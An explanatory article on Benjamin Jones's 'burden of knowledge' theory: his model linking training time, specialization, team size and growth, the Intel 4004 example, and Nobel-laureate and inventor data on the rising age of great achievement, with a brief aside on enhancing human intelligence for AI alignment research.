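# The burden of knowledge: why innovators start later and specialize more, and whether higher intelligence would change that

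## What the burden of knowledge is

The burden of knowledge is an idea from the economics of innovation. As a field accumulates knowledge, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they train for longer, specialize more narrowly, or both. The name comes from Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Jones (2005) proposed that this burden explains why inventors were narrowing their specialties and working in larger teams. He also thought it could help explain why productivity growth has not sped up in modern economies, even though they employ far more researchers than they used to.

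The argument starts from two observations that hardly anyone would dispute. Nobody starts life at the research frontier, the point in a field beyond which nobody yet knows the answers; people have to study their way there. And the frontier moves, so students in different decades have different distances to cover. Jones (2010), in *As Science Evolves, How Can Science Policy?*, puts this in terms of Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants: you first have to climb up their backs, and the climb can get harder as knowledge accumulates. In the simplest version, a researcher needs to know three results in order to attack a fourth. Once somebody has settled the fourth, the next cohort has four results to learn. (The distance can also shrink, if a new theory makes much of the old learning unnecessary.)

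Jones counts 941,000 journal articles published worldwide in 2006, with the annual number growing by about 5.5% a year and so doubling every 13 years. If a person has time to absorb only a fixed number of papers, and the total number of papers grows by 5.5% a year, the share that person can absorb shrinks at about the same rate.

This measure is crude, because a newcomer can ignore most articles and a good textbook compresses hundreds of them into a chapter. The burden is the foundational knowledge that people need before they can contribute. Jones (2008) admits in *Age and Great Invention* that this is difficult to measure directly, so he infers it from two things that are easier to observe.

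### Distance, breadth and training time

Call the distance to the frontier D. It is how much a person must learn, per unit of breadth, before original work is possible. Breadth, b, is how wide a stretch of the frontier that person masters: a chemist might become an expert in making metal alloys, or might take on both alloys and organic compounds, which is a larger b. Training time, E, is the number of years the person spends learning before research begins. Jones relates them by

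E = bD, or equivalently D = E/b.

The time it takes to acquire expertise is like the area of a rectangle whose width is the breadth of the expertise and whose height is the distance to the frontier of knowledge.

Suppose researchers in some field used to train for 8 years and now train for 10, while their breadth has fallen by a fifth, from 1 to 0.8. The distance, which is training time divided by breadth, has grown from 8/1 = 8 to 10/0.8 = 12.5. That is an increase of 56%, compared with 25% for training time alone. A researcher who wanted to be as broad as the previous generation would now need 12.5 years of training.

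Training time could also have risen for reasons unrelated to the frontier. People who expect longer careers have more reason to invest in education. In Jones's formal model, researchers study more as the economy grows, even if the distance to the frontier stays constant, because education pays better. But if the distance stayed at 8, longer training should make researchers broader, with ten years giving a breadth of 1.25. A fall in breadth alone is just as ambiguous, since people may simply prefer to specialize. In that case, they should finish training sooner, because a breadth of 0.8 at the same distance takes only 6.4 years. Longer training and narrower expertise together are hard to explain without a growing distance.

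D = E/b holds by definition, so the evidence for this inference comes entirely from the measurements of E and b. Breadth is hard to measure, so Jones relies on proxies, such as how often an inventor switches technological fields between patents. The formula also treats every year of training as a year of learning. If students spend part of their training waiting for a job or collecting credentials, E/b overstates the distance.

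### An idea too wide for one engineer

Besides spending years in study, a person with narrower expertise can have an idea but lack the knowledge to carry it out. Jones illustrates this problem with the microprocessor, a computer's central processing unit on a single chip. The history of Intel's 4004 is a good example.

In April 1969 Intel, a young company that planned to sell memory chips, agreed to make calculator chips for a Japanese firm that sold calculators under the Busicom brand. The customer's engineers had designed seven specialized chips. According to the design team's own account (Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, 1996), Ted Hoff was assigned only to act as liaison with the visiting engineers, but he became curious about their design and was surprised at how complicated it was. Hoff had programmed general-purpose computers and built hardware for them at Stanford. He saw that a small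 general-purpose processor, running programs stored in memory, could replace much of the special circuitry. Stanley Mazor, who had helped design a computer at Fairchild Semiconductor, joined him in September. They refined the architecture and wrote sample programs to show that it could run a calculator. Busicom's managers chose the Intel design in October.

Masatoshi Shima, one of the Busicom engineers, stayed at Intel until December to write calculator programs for the new architecture. The chip design had to wait about six months, because neither Hoff nor Mazor had ever designed a chip and Intel had committed all of its designers of that type of circuit to memory products. Chip design began in April 1970, when Intel hired Federico Faggin, who had co-developed the relevant manufacturing process at Fairchild. In the Computer History Museum's *Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor on their contributions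 to the Intel 4004* (2006), an oral history, Hoff recalls that he and Mazor had made rough sketches to estimate the number of transistors. Faggin told them the sketches were no use to him and started from scratch. To be fast and dense enough, for instance, the chip needed a kind of circuit that most engineers thought impossible in that process without an extra manufacturing step, and Faggin knew how to build it. Shima, who came back from Japan that April, did the detailed logic design. The processor, with about 2,300 transistors, first worked in January 1971.

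Intel had the architecture, the customer and the contract, but it had to wait for a designer because the people who had the idea could not turn it into a chip. Hoff says it was a tremendous advantage that Faggin had worked on computers before, and that a typical chip designer might not have managed nearly as well. So a team does not fully replace broad individuals. Its members need enough shared knowledge to understand one another, and that knowledge also takes time to learn.

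But some of this teamwork had causes other than the limits of one person's knowledge. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Chip Hall of Fame*, Faggin found on arrival that he had less than six months to design four chips, and even an engineer with all the necessary knowledge would have wanted help. Aspray (1997), in *The Intel 4004 Microprocessor*, counts raising capital and marketing among the many parts of the invention, and those take several people however much there is to know. The case also doesn't prove that nobody could have understood the whole problem. Laws (2018), in *Who Invented the Microprocessor?*, describes several competing claims to the first microprocessor, among them a processor chip by Lee Boysel, who started the design at Fairchild and had working chips at his own company in April 1969. The 4004 is a good illustration of the mechanism, but finding out whether the mechanism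 has become stronger over time requires data on many inventors.

### Other reasons progress might slow

If each researcher contributes less than researchers used to, a growing distance to the frontier is only one possible reason. Four others are often proposed, and they can all be true at once. The explanations differ mostly in what they imply about when researchers start, how much they specialize, and how many of them work together.

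| Explanation | Age | Breadth | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | Later start to research | Narrower | Larger |
| Fishing out | No clear change | No change | No clear change |
| Duplicated work | No change | No change | No change |
| Ageing population | Older achievers, same starting age | No change | No change |
| Institutions that delay careers | Later start to research | Same or wider | No clear change |

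Fishing out is the idea that people make the easier discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder even for a fully trained person. Before Jones, this was the usual explanation among growth economists for why innovation might be getting harder. Jones calls the trends in age, specialization and team size "orthogonal" to it, meaning that fishing out gives no particular reason to expect them. That is perhaps slightly overstated. If the remaining problems are bigger, they might take longer to solve and need more people, which would raise both the age of achievement and the size of teams. This is why the table lists "no clear change" rather than "no change". Fishing out is much harder to connect to narrower expertise, so breadth is the better test. Output per researcher can't distinguish the two explanations. As Jones points out, any fall in the number or size of innovations could come from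 narrower expertise or from fewer easy discoveries being left, and he allows for both.

Crowding leads researchers to duplicate each other's work. When several firms race for the same patent, for example, one wins and the others have spent their money on something that already exists. The more researchers there are in a specialty, the more often this happens and the less the average researcher adds. Jones includes this effect in his model alongside the burden of knowledge. Researchers in the model respond by spreading themselves evenly over the available specialties, but crowding gives them no reason to train for longer or to master a narrower range of knowledge. Crowding also depends on how many people are working now, so in principle it would ease if half of them left, but the distance to the frontier would stay the same.

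An ageing population can raise the age of achievement without any change in how research works. If there are more 50-year-old scientists for every 25-year-old, a larger share of great discoveries will come from 50-year-olds, even if a scientist's chances at each age stay the same. (An older population slows progress only if older scientists are less productive.) Jones attributes roughly three years of an eight-year rise in the age of great achievement over the 20th century to this effect. But an ageing population doesn't make scientists start later. A 25-year-old in an old population should be as likely to make a discovery as one in a young population, so the way to test for a later start is to check how productive people are at the beginning of their careers.

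The institutional explanation is the hardest rival to dismiss, because it also implies a later start. Perhaps research has become expensive, grants go to people with reputations, and young scientists spend extra years as students and assistants to earn one. Jones accepts that this may be happening, but objects that the age at which prizewinning economists did their great work also rose substantially, though they have had little need for large grants. This is evidence against the explanation based on grants, but weaker evidence against one in which universities demand a longer record before they hire anyone.

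The decline in breadth is a stronger argument that the distance to the frontier has grown. If the distance had not changed and institutions merely kept people in training longer, people would have more time to learn and should end up broader, or at least no narrower. But institutions can also reward narrowness. Jones warns that grant agencies and tenure systems that favour narrow work will get more of it. A system that both delayed careers and rewarded specialization would lengthen training and reduce breadth without changing the real distance, and we would wrongly infer from D = E/b that the distance had grown. Evidence from inventors in many settings helps, because companies, universities and government laboratories are unlikely to have all made the same mistake.

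Young scientists have become less likely to win grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and its former director Elias Zerhouni called this the most important challenge facing American science. Institutions can fix the problem by funding younger people if their own practices are the cause. But if scientists now need longer to learn what their field already knows, many younger ones are not yet ready to do their best work, and giving them large grants would not make them ready.

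### Where intelligence comes in

The question of intelligence comes from people who doubt that today's researchers can solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. They want to raise human intelligence so that more capable researchers can try. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might succeed. A related page there, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, allows that they would need years or decades, with the race to build superhuman AI halted in the meantime. Benson-Tilsen (2026), in *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, favours engineering the genomes of future children and accepts a delay of at least 15 or 20 years while they grow up. The time needed to reach the frontier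 of knowledge could add to that delay and limit the gain, since even a brilliant newcomer begins by knowing nothing. But a brilliant newcomer may also learn faster, and D = E/b has no term for the speed of learning. Jones wrote in 2005 that passing on knowledge more quickly could in principle outpace the growth of knowledge itself. He expected physiological limits on how quickly knowledge can be passed on, and raising intelligence would be an attempt to shift them.

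## Jones's model of training, breadth and growth

The equation D = E/b can't predict how people will respond when the distance to the frontier grows, or whether they will still go into research. Jones built a model of these decisions, which he circulated in draft from 2004 and published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2009. Everyone in the model picks a career at birth, and those who pick research also decide how much to learn. E now stands for the cost of an education, in the same units as income, instead of the years it takes. (Years of study come back in an extension.)

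### The circle of knowledge

Jones arranges all knowledge around a circle with a circumference of 1. One stretch might be electronics, another biochemistry, another economics. A future researcher picks a starting point on the circle, s, and a breadth, b, which is the length of the arc she will master from there. To master any point on the arc, she has to cover the whole distance to the frontier, D. At any one date D is the same all the way round, so she learns b × D in total and pays

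E = (bD)^ε.

The exponent ε (epsilon) sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. If ε = 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much, and if ε = 2, it costs four times as much. Jones requires only that ε is positive.

He then ties the distance to the economy's productivity level, X, which is output per production worker:

D = X^δ.

When productivity rises by 1%, the distance grows by δ (delta) percent. With δ = 1.5, a doubling of productivity makes the distance 2.8 times as long. Jones leaves the sign of δ open, because new ideas can replace or simplify old ones. An online essay, *against the burden of knowledge*, emphasizes this possibility, noting that astronomers who replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses did not need Ptolemy's epicycles. A negative δ captures this only roughly, since the distance then shrinks smoothly as the economy grows, whereas real revolutions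 come in jumps.

### What a researcher earns

Once educated, a researcher has ideas at random moments. Each idea raises X a little, and she licenses it to firms until the patent runs out. Her average contribution to X per year, θ (theta), is

θ = X^χ L^(−σ) b^β.

The first term is the effect of existing technology. If χ (chi) is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is negative, they make researchers less productive, because the easier discoveries have already been made. L is the number of people in her specialty, and σ (sigma) is the strength of crowding, or duplicated work. The last term is the benefit of breadth, and β (beta) is its strength. Jones includes it because a broader person has more facts, theories and methods from which to make something new. Her income is θ multiplied by the size of the market, which is the number of production workers who will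 use the idea while the patent lasts.

Each idea requires expertise over a stretch of the circle of random length k. In the 2004 draft, Jones contrasts a statistician, who may be able to develop a new method alone, with an engineer who has an idea for a space shuttle. If k is larger than the researcher's breadth, b, the researcher recruits the smallest team that covers the missing expertise. An idea with k = 0.5 takes three people whose breadth is 0.2, or five whose breadth is 0.1.

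The alternative to research is ordinary production work, which requires no education. Firms pay out the gains from patented ideas as royalties, so a production worker's wage equals the productivity level z years earlier, where z is the life of a patent.

### Why education takes a constant share of income

Let V be the value at birth of everything a researcher expects to earn from licences, and let U be what remains after she has paid for her education, so U = V − E. Suppose she considers becoming 1% broader. Her earnings would rise by β percent, which is worth βV/100. The cost of her education would rise by ε percent, or εE/100. She keeps adding breadth until the two are equal:

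βV = εE.

Education therefore costs a fraction β/ε of her gross earnings. Putting U + E in place of V and rearranging gives

E/U = β/(ε − β).

The appendix of the 2005 working paper mistakenly inverts this ratio, but this doesn't affect the later steps, which rely only on the ratio being constant. The solution requires ε to be larger than β. Otherwise extra breadth is always worth acquiring and everyone learns the whole circle, a case that Jones sets aside.

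If research paid better than production work over a lifetime, more people would go into research until crowding removed the advantage. So U has to equal a production worker's lifetime income, which grows at the same rate as the economy, g. Since E is a constant share of U, spending on education also grows at g.

From here it is a short step to breadth. If (bD)^ε grows at rate g, the amount that each researcher learns, bD, grows at g/ε. The distance grows at δg. Breadth grows at the difference between them:

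growth of b = (1/ε − δ) × g.

Breadth therefore shrinks only if δ is greater than 1/ε. The distance to the frontier can grow without reducing breadth, because each generation is richer than the last and can afford to learn more. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.5, for example, the distance grows every year and researchers still become broader.

This threshold depends on the assumption that the price of learning doesn't rise with wages. Teaching is mostly labour, and teachers' pay tends to rise with everyone else's. If the cost of a given education rose in step with wages, a richer generation could afford no more knowledge than its parents, and breadth would shrink whenever δ was above zero.

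### The growth equation

If L_R researchers each add θ to productivity every year, productivity grows at the rate g = θL_R/X. For that rate to stay constant, θL_R has to grow as fast as X. The number of researchers grows in the long run at the rate of population growth, gL, so g must equal gL plus the growth rate of θ. The formula for θ gives its growth rate as χg − σgL + β × (growth of b). Substituting the result for breadth and collecting the terms in g gives

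g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)).

The values below are for illustration only. (They imply that an education costs half of a researcher's gross lifetime earnings, which is far too much.)

| Symbol | Value | Meaning of that value |
|---|---|---|
| σ, crowding | 0.25 | With twice as many people in a specialty, each contributes 16% less |
| χ, effect of existing technology | 0.5 | When X doubles, each researcher adds 41% more to it |
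| β, benefit of breadth | 0.5 | A researcher with half the breadth contributes 29% less |
| ε, cost of learning | 1 | Twice the knowledge costs twice as much |
| gL, population growth | 1% | The number of researchers also grows by 1% a year |

With δ = 1, the distance grows at the same rate as the education budget, so breadth stays the same. Growth is 0.75% / 0.5 = 1.5% a year. With δ = 1.5, growth is 0.75% / 0.75 = 1% a year, and breadth shrinks by 0.5% a year. After 50 years at δ = 1.5, the distance has slightly more than doubled, researchers learn about 64% more than their predecessors did, and each covers 22% less of the circle.

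Fishing out can also lower growth to 1% a year. This happens if χ falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while δ stays at 1, but breadth and team size don't change. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, falls by about 1% a year in both economies, because the growth rate is constant while the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. It therefore can't be used to tell the two economies apart. It also falls by about 1% a year in the economy that grows at 1.5%, so in the long run of this model, a heavier burden slows growth but doesn't make research productivity fall any faster.

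Growth also stops if the population stops growing. This feature comes from an older line of growth models, in which each percentage point of growth takes more researchers than the one before. The exception is when χ − β(δ − 1/ε) equals exactly 1. A fixed number of researchers could then sustain growth forever, and a growing population would make the growth rate rise without limit. In the example, the expression reaches 1 if δ falls to 0, so these numbers can't describe an economy whose frontier doesn't move.

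In the lecture slides *Human Capital and Innovation*, Jones (2022) uses a simpler version of the model, with ε = 1, to compare the burden of knowledge with two other accounts of how ideas arise. Fishing out makes χ negative. Recombination, the view that inventions are new combinations of existing ideas, can make χ as high as 1, because every discovery opens up more combinations. On its own, recombination can't explain why growth failed to accelerate as the number of researchers rose, but the burden of knowledge can reconcile the two. With χ = 1, β = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, ideas are plentiful, but researchers' narrower expertise takes away part of the benefit. χ − β(δ − 1) is then only 0.75, so steady growth still requires a growing number of researchers.

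### Six predictions

Three of the model's predictions are about successive generations and three compare fields at one time.

1. Each generation of researchers gets more education than the one before.
2. Each generation is more specialized, if δ is greater than 1/ε.
3. Teams grow, under the same condition.
4. Researchers are more specialized in fields where the distance to the frontier is greater.
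5. Teams are larger in those fields.
6. Researchers in different fields get the same amount of education.

Prediction 1 is a surprise because it has no condition attached: education rises with incomes, even if the distance to the frontier never changes.

Prediction 6, that training is equally long in fields with more to learn, is odder still. Jones gives each field its own circle, with its own distance and supply of opportunities. People move between fields until lifetime incomes are equal, and since education is a constant share of income, education is equal too. If one field has twice the distance of another, its researchers master half the breadth. That makes them less productive, so the field has to be less crowded for them to earn as much. With the example's values for β and σ, and equally good opportunities, it would have only a quarter as many researchers.

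Specialization makes teams larger mostly because narrower researchers need more people to cover the knowledge an idea requires. If that stretch of knowledge is equally likely to be anything from 0 to the whole circle, researchers with a breadth of 0.2 work in teams of three on average, and researchers with a breadth of 0.1 in teams of 5.5. But narrower researchers may also have narrower ideas. Jones shows in the appendix that teams still grow as long as the typical width of a researcher's ideas (her "reach") shrinks by a smaller percentage than her expertise (her "grasp"). If both shrink by the same percentage, specialization can increase without making teams larger.

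The working paper derives the predictions first and then tests them on patent data. The published article starts with the six facts about inventors and then offers the model as a way they could arise together. It is perhaps safer to read them as the article presents them, as facts that one model can account for, because Jones didn't forecast them before anyone had looked at the data.

### When study takes time

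Students lose years of research as well as money. The appendix of the working paper adds this by letting training last

T = α ln(bD)

years, during which the researcher earns nothing. Because of the logarithm (ln), every doubling of what she learns adds the same number of years. If α (alpha) is 5, it adds about 3.5.

Education still takes a constant share of income in this version, and the six predictions survive. The difference is that a rising burden can now slow growth even if nobody narrows, since people spend more of their lives in training. In the special case where breadth stays constant, Jones gives the growth rate as

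g = (1 − σ)gL / (1 − χ + (α/ε)(φ + gL)),

where φ (phi) is the chance of dying in any given year. Take α = 5 and φ = 2%, which is an average remaining life of 50 years, and keep the other values. Growth falls from 1.5% to about 1.2% a year, and training lengthens by a little over half a year per decade.

In Jones's model, the lengthening depends on training having a monetary cost, E, as well as taking years. Suppose that time were the only cost, and that training took bD years, as in the simple equation. A researcher who trained for 1% longer would be 1% broader and earn β percent more, but would also start later. If each year of delay costs a fraction r of lifetime income, the best length of training is β/r, which is ten years when β = 0.5 and r = 5%. This length doesn't depend on the distance to the frontier, so every generation would train for ten years, and expertise would narrow as the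 distance grew. Longer training would need some other cause, such as longer careers.

### Free teams, equal ability and the value of breadth

Jones's model drastically simplifies teamwork. A researcher with an idea finds her teammates at once, and the team carries out the idea instantly. She keeps all the profit because her teammates are interchangeable with other specialists, so competition drives their pay to zero. By contrast, Intel's microprocessor project waited about six months for a chip designer. Jones notes that if teams are costly, or if members share the income, narrow researchers will abandon some of their wider ideas. Breadth is then worth more, and a larger β is a simple way to represent this. Raising β from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers growth in the δ = 1.5 example from 1% to about 0.86% a year, but the threshold for narrowing stays at 1/ε, so the model's predictions still hold.

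It would be a bigger problem if the difficulty of teamwork changed over time. Kim, Olmstead-Rumsey and Wang mention declining communication costs among the topics that existing models of inventor teams study. If email and video calls make it easier to work with specialists elsewhere, researchers have less need to be broad themselves. They could then specialize more and form larger teams, as in predictions 2 and 3, even if the distance to the frontier had not grown. They would also spend a smaller share of their income on education, but with incomes rising, the total could still go up, so the trend in education might not distinguish the two explanations.

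Jones also assumes that all innovators are equally able. If one were instead twice as productive as her colleagues at any given breadth, she would gain more from breadth and choose more of it. With β = 0.5 and ε = 1, she would choose four times the breadth, spend four times as much on education and earn four times the lifetime income. (A faster learner would instead spend less to acquire the same knowledge.) Education within a generation would then be equal only among people of equal ability, and research would pay no better than ordinary work only for someone undecided between the two.

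If people differ in ability, who goes into research also matters. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, report that the share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s. They estimate ability from earnings, including the earnings of people who moved into or out of research, and conclude that the average researcher's ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. Some of the apparent effect of a growing burden, or of fishing out, would then come from this decline in ability. The decline should stop once the share of researchers stops rising, and in a 2026 appendix Ekerdt and Wu show that selection doesn't change the long-run growth rate in their model. This suggests that the form of Jones's growth equation could still hold, but that estimates of its parameters from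 past data would be too pessimistic. In the growth models they consider, correcting for the fall in ability nearly doubles predicted long-run growth.

The same appendix shows that ability is hard to separate from the burden of knowledge. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received roughly 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu read this as a sign of lower ability, but say the burden of knowledge could explain part of the gap by making experience less valuable.

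Unequal ability affects teams too. In the 2022 slides, Jones reports estimates from 24 million articles and 3.9 million patents of how a team's impact depends on its members. The best fit lies between the geometric and harmonic means of the members' individual impacts, which gives weaker members more weight than a simple average would. For two researchers whose solo papers would have impacts of 9 and 1, those means are 3 and 1.8. Working in a pair multiplies the result by 1.85, so their joint paper would have an impact between 3.3 and 5.6, less than that of the stronger researcher's solo paper. Jones also finds that researchers tend to team up with others of similar productivity. So as expertise narrows, able researchers depend increasingly on finding able colleagues in the specialties they lack.

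Only the assumption that breadth helps connects specialization to slower growth. If β were zero, a researcher would gain nothing from breadth, learn as narrow a field as possible and leave the rest to teammates. The growth rate would be (1 − σ)gL/(1 − χ), whatever happened to the distance. Teams would be huge, but since large teams have no drawbacks in the model, the burden of knowledge would do no harm. Jones assumes that β is positive and doesn't estimate it.

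*Specialists and Generalists* (2011) models the choice differently. It assumes that each new area takes a considerable fixed amount of effort to enter, because the researcher must learn a new literature and new jargon. Breadth is then worthwhile only under particular conditions, such as when outsiders face high barriers to working on a field's problems, or when different parts of a problem call for skills from different disciplines. So β may be large in some kinds of research and close to zero in others, and the same growth in distance would do more damage where β is large.

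Breadth in Jones's model also means reaching the frontier at every point on the arc, so textbook knowledge of a second field doesn't count. But having an idea may take much less knowledge than carrying it out. Ted Hoff, for instance, had the idea for the 4004 without knowing how to design a chip. If a passing acquaintance with neighbouring fields is often enough to have an idea, researchers can stay broad in this weaker sense with little extra study, and narrower expertise will slow growth by less than the equation implies.

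## The rising age of great achievement

In Jones's model, each generation of researchers gets more education than the one before, so if education takes time, each generation should also start research later. The longest record of when people did important work is in Jones's *Age and Great Invention*. It covers the 547 people who won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry, medicine or economics between 1901 and 2003, and 286 inventors from two almanacs that list notable advances in technology by year. The inventors include Frank Whittle (the jet engine), Virginia Apgar (the health score for newborn babies) and Steve Wozniak (an early personal computer).

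He dated each achievement to when the person did the work, because the prize can come many years later. He used biographies to find the period of the key research for all but three of the laureates. About a quarter of the laureates won for several contributions, and for those he used the middle year.

The average age at great achievement is about 39 in both groups. Only 7% of the people in the data had produced their great achievement by 26, the age at which Dirac and Einstein made major contributions. About 42% did so in their thirties, 30% in their forties and 14% after 50.

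Over the 20th century these ages rose. The table gives the trend in years per century.

| Comparison | Nobel laureates | Great inventors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Within the same field | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| Within the same field and country of birth | 7.8 | 8.2 |

The trend is steeper within fields and countries because great work has shifted towards fields and countries where people do it younger, which hides part of the increase in the overall average. The estimates in the first row are not very precise, with 95% intervals of roughly 3 to 8.5 years for the laureates and 0.3 to 9.4 years for the inventors. But the two trends are similar even though only 7% of the people appear on both lists, which is reassuring. Individual ages also vary a lot around the average. Among the laureates, the year of the achievement explains only about 3% of the differences.

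The age of the inventors in the almanacs rose about as much as the age of the Nobel laureates. This is a good check on whether the Nobel committees' taste changed, because the almanacs list inventions and don't honour careers. If the committees came to prefer scientists with a lifetime of work behind them, the average age of laureates would rise even if discoveries came as early as ever. Selection could also lower the average age, because scientists have to be alive to receive the prize, so a long delay favours those who did the work young.

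The list stops with the 2003 prizes, and the most recent achievement by a laureate on it dates from 1998. Adding the prizes through 2026 would still reveal little about the past decade or two, because committees often take that long to recognize a discovery.

### An older population or a later start?

In a hypothetical country, all researchers are either 25 or 50. Six in ten are 25, and researchers of both ages are equally productive, so the average age of great achievement is 35. If the age mix shifts until six in ten are 50, the average rises to 40. If the mix stays the same but the 25-year-olds become half as productive, the average rises to about 39. We can't tell from the average alone which of these changes happened.

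To separate them, Jones brings in census data on how many people there were of each age. He restricts this part of the analysis to the 294 innovators born in the United States, where good data go back to 1900. The probability that a person of age a produced a given achievement is

P(a) = p(a)x(a) / Σ p(a)x(a),

where p(a) is the share of the population at that age, and x(a) is "innovation potential", the average capacity of people of that age to produce a great achievement. The sum runs over all ages. The census supplies p(a) and the dates of the achievements supply P(a), so he can estimate x(a).

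He builds x(a) from two S-shaped curves that can each shift over the century. One rises early in life as people finish their education and start active careers, and the other declines later. The midpoint of the first curve, the average age at which active careers start, moves from about 23 in 1900 to about 31 in 2000. In the version that uses the ages of scientists and engineers, the curve implies that 94% of potential great innovators were already active at 30 in 1900, but only about a third were in 2000. The peak of x(a) moves from about age 30 to nearly 40.

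The second curve barely moves, so people lost productive years at the start of their careers without gaining any at the end. This reduces their potential lifetime output.

Jones estimated the "start of an active career" from the ages at which great achievements appear, not from records of when these people began research. The margin of error is also wide. The same version gives a delay of 8.3 years, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 14. When Jones includes innovators from all countries, still using American population data, the delay is about 5 years. The lack of a gain later in life is also uncertain. When he also lets the spread of the two curves change, the decline in later life comes one to three years later in three American versions, with standard errors of three to seven years. A modest gain for older innovators would be hard to detect in so small a sample.

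Older scientists may still do a lot of good work. In *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns*, Gingras, Larivière and colleagues (2008) studied professors in Quebec between 2000 and 2007. Among those still publishing, older professors wrote more papers that ranked in the most-cited tenth of their field, up to age 70. The study compares different people at different ages, so it can't show whether 60-year-olds are more productive than 60-year-olds used to be. It also leaves out those who had stopped publishing, whereas the estimate of innovation potential counts them.

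Jones uses the two curves to split the increase in the average age of great achievement. If he holds the population at its 1950 age structure and lets productivity change, the average rises by about 5 years. If he holds productivity at its 1950 pattern and lets the population age, it rises by about 3. Together these match the eight-year trend. Most of the population effect came in the first two-thirds of the century, and the baby boomers made the workforce younger in the 1970s and 1980s.

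An earlier version of the study included athletes for comparison. According to NBER's *Great Inventions Come Later in Life* (2005), a summary of that version, the ages of track and field record-setters and most valuable players in ball games did not shift over time. Scientists have more to learn than their predecessors did, while the rules athletes must learn are roughly the same. The comparison is only suggestive, because an athlete's best age depends on the body much more than a scientist's does, but it counts against the idea that people in general now reach their peak later.

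### Doctorates and world wars

The most direct sign of longer training is the age at which laureates finished their formal education. Jones found this age for 93% of them, nearly all of whom had a doctorate as their highest degree. It averaged 26.5 and rose by about 4 years per century, which is half of the eight-year delay in the start of active careers. Postdoctoral positions and on-the-job training, which come after the doctorate, could explain some of the other half, but so could years spent looking for a post.

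Within physics, chemistry and medicine, the ages at doctorate and at great achievement rise and fall together, and in physics both fell in the early 20th century, around the time of the quantum revolution. A cause that affected all scientists equally, such as better health, would not produce these differences between fields. In economics the averages are less informative, because there are only 53 laureates and a few of them took their doctorates very late. But 32% of the economics laureates who finished their highest degree before 1950 did so before they turned 25, compared with 7% of those who finished later.

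Still, anything that slows down a whole career would delay both the doctorate and the discovery. The world wars provide a better test because they interrupted training for reasons unrelated to the science. Whether a war broke out while someone was between degrees depended largely on when they happened to be born. Jones compared the laureates who were between degrees in 1914 or 1939 with the rest. The ranges below cover his estimates with and without adjustments for field and country of birth.

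| Delay, in years | First World War (10 people) | Second World War (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Age at doctorate | 1.9 to 2.3 | 1.9 to 2.0 |
| Time between degrees | 2.2 to 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Age at great achievement | 0.3 to 0.4 | 2.3 to 2.7 |

The Second World War appears to have delayed scientists' best work by about as much as it delayed their doctorates. If scientists became creative at a certain age, a later doctorate should not have changed when they did their best work. The estimated effect of the First World War on the age of achievement is close to zero, but it is based on only ten people and has a standard error of 2.7 years. The true delay could have been zero or five years, so this estimate is weak evidence either way.

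The comparison in the table probably overstates the delay caused by the war, because a student who takes eight years between degrees is twice as likely to be between them when a war starts as one who takes four. The 1939 group would therefore contain a larger share of slow students than the other laureates even if the war had delayed nobody. If half of all students take four years and half take eight, the average is six years, but the average among those between degrees on any given date is about 6.7. Repeating the comparison for a peacetime year such as 1925 would show how much of the delay comes from this effect.

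Another of Jones's results avoids the problem, because it depends only on a person's age. People who lived through either war between the ages of 20 and 25 were substantially less likely to produce a great achievement between 25 and 30, even though the war was over by then. He mentions this briefly and gives no figures. Damaged universities and shortages after the war could have contributed, but the result suggests that people had to make up the lost training.

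### Longer lives

Training could also have lengthened because people expected longer careers. Jones examines this with a simple model of a researcher who chooses her years of training, E, to maximize her lifetime output. Let f(E) be how productive that training makes her, g(a) her natural ability at age a, and T the age at which she dies. She should keep studying until

f′(E) × ∫ g(a) da = f(E) × g(E),

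where the integral runs from E to T. The left side is the benefit of a little more study, which raises her output for the rest of her career. The right side is the output she gives up by not starting work yet.

A longer life makes more study worthwhile because it leaves more years in which to use it. If a researcher starts training at 20, retires at 60, has constant ability, and produces annual output proportional to the fourth root of the years spent training, the best choice is eight years of training. Five more working years at full productivity would raise that to nine. But if the researcher were only a fifth as productive after 60, the five extra years would justify only about ten more weeks of training.

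Great achievements are uncommon after 60, and a white American boy aged ten in 1900 could already expect to live past that age. Longer lives also can't explain why the ages of physicists changed so differently from those of other scientists. So longer lives probably explain little of the delay. They would explain none of it if reaching the frontier took a fixed number of years and further study brought no benefit, because then everyone would train for exactly that long.

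### Learning delay and waiting delay

So far the evidence suggests that training got longer and that people can't easily skip it, but not what they do with the extra years. A *learning delay* is time that a person spends acquiring knowledge she needs for original work. A *waiting delay* is time after she has that knowledge, when she still lacks a degree, a job or a grant. Only the first belongs in the E of E = bD. (Learning could also take longer because teaching got worse, but Jones points out that it would have had to get very much worse to cause a delay of eight years.)

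We can't tell from the wars whether training delays achievement because people need the knowledge or because they need the credential. A veteran needed a doctorate to get an academic post, whether or not he still needed what it would teach him. A doctorate can be little more than a formality. Maurice Allais, Ronald Coase and Richard Stone, who all won the Nobel prize in economics, received their doctorates at 38, 41 and 44, after years of successful research.

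Waiting for an independent position affects the age of great achievement less than it affects most other measures, because this age is based on when the work was done. A scientist who makes a discovery as an assistant is counted at her age at the time, even if she doesn't get her own laboratory for another ten years. Waiting affects this measure only if it keeps people from working on their own ideas, which it may well do.

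### First patents and first papers

Inventors can apply for a patent without a degree, a university post or a grant, so waiting for these should have relatively little effect on their age at first patent. Jones found that this age rose by 0.66 years per decade between 1985 and 1999. That is close to the trend among great inventors, although it comes from only 15 years of data.

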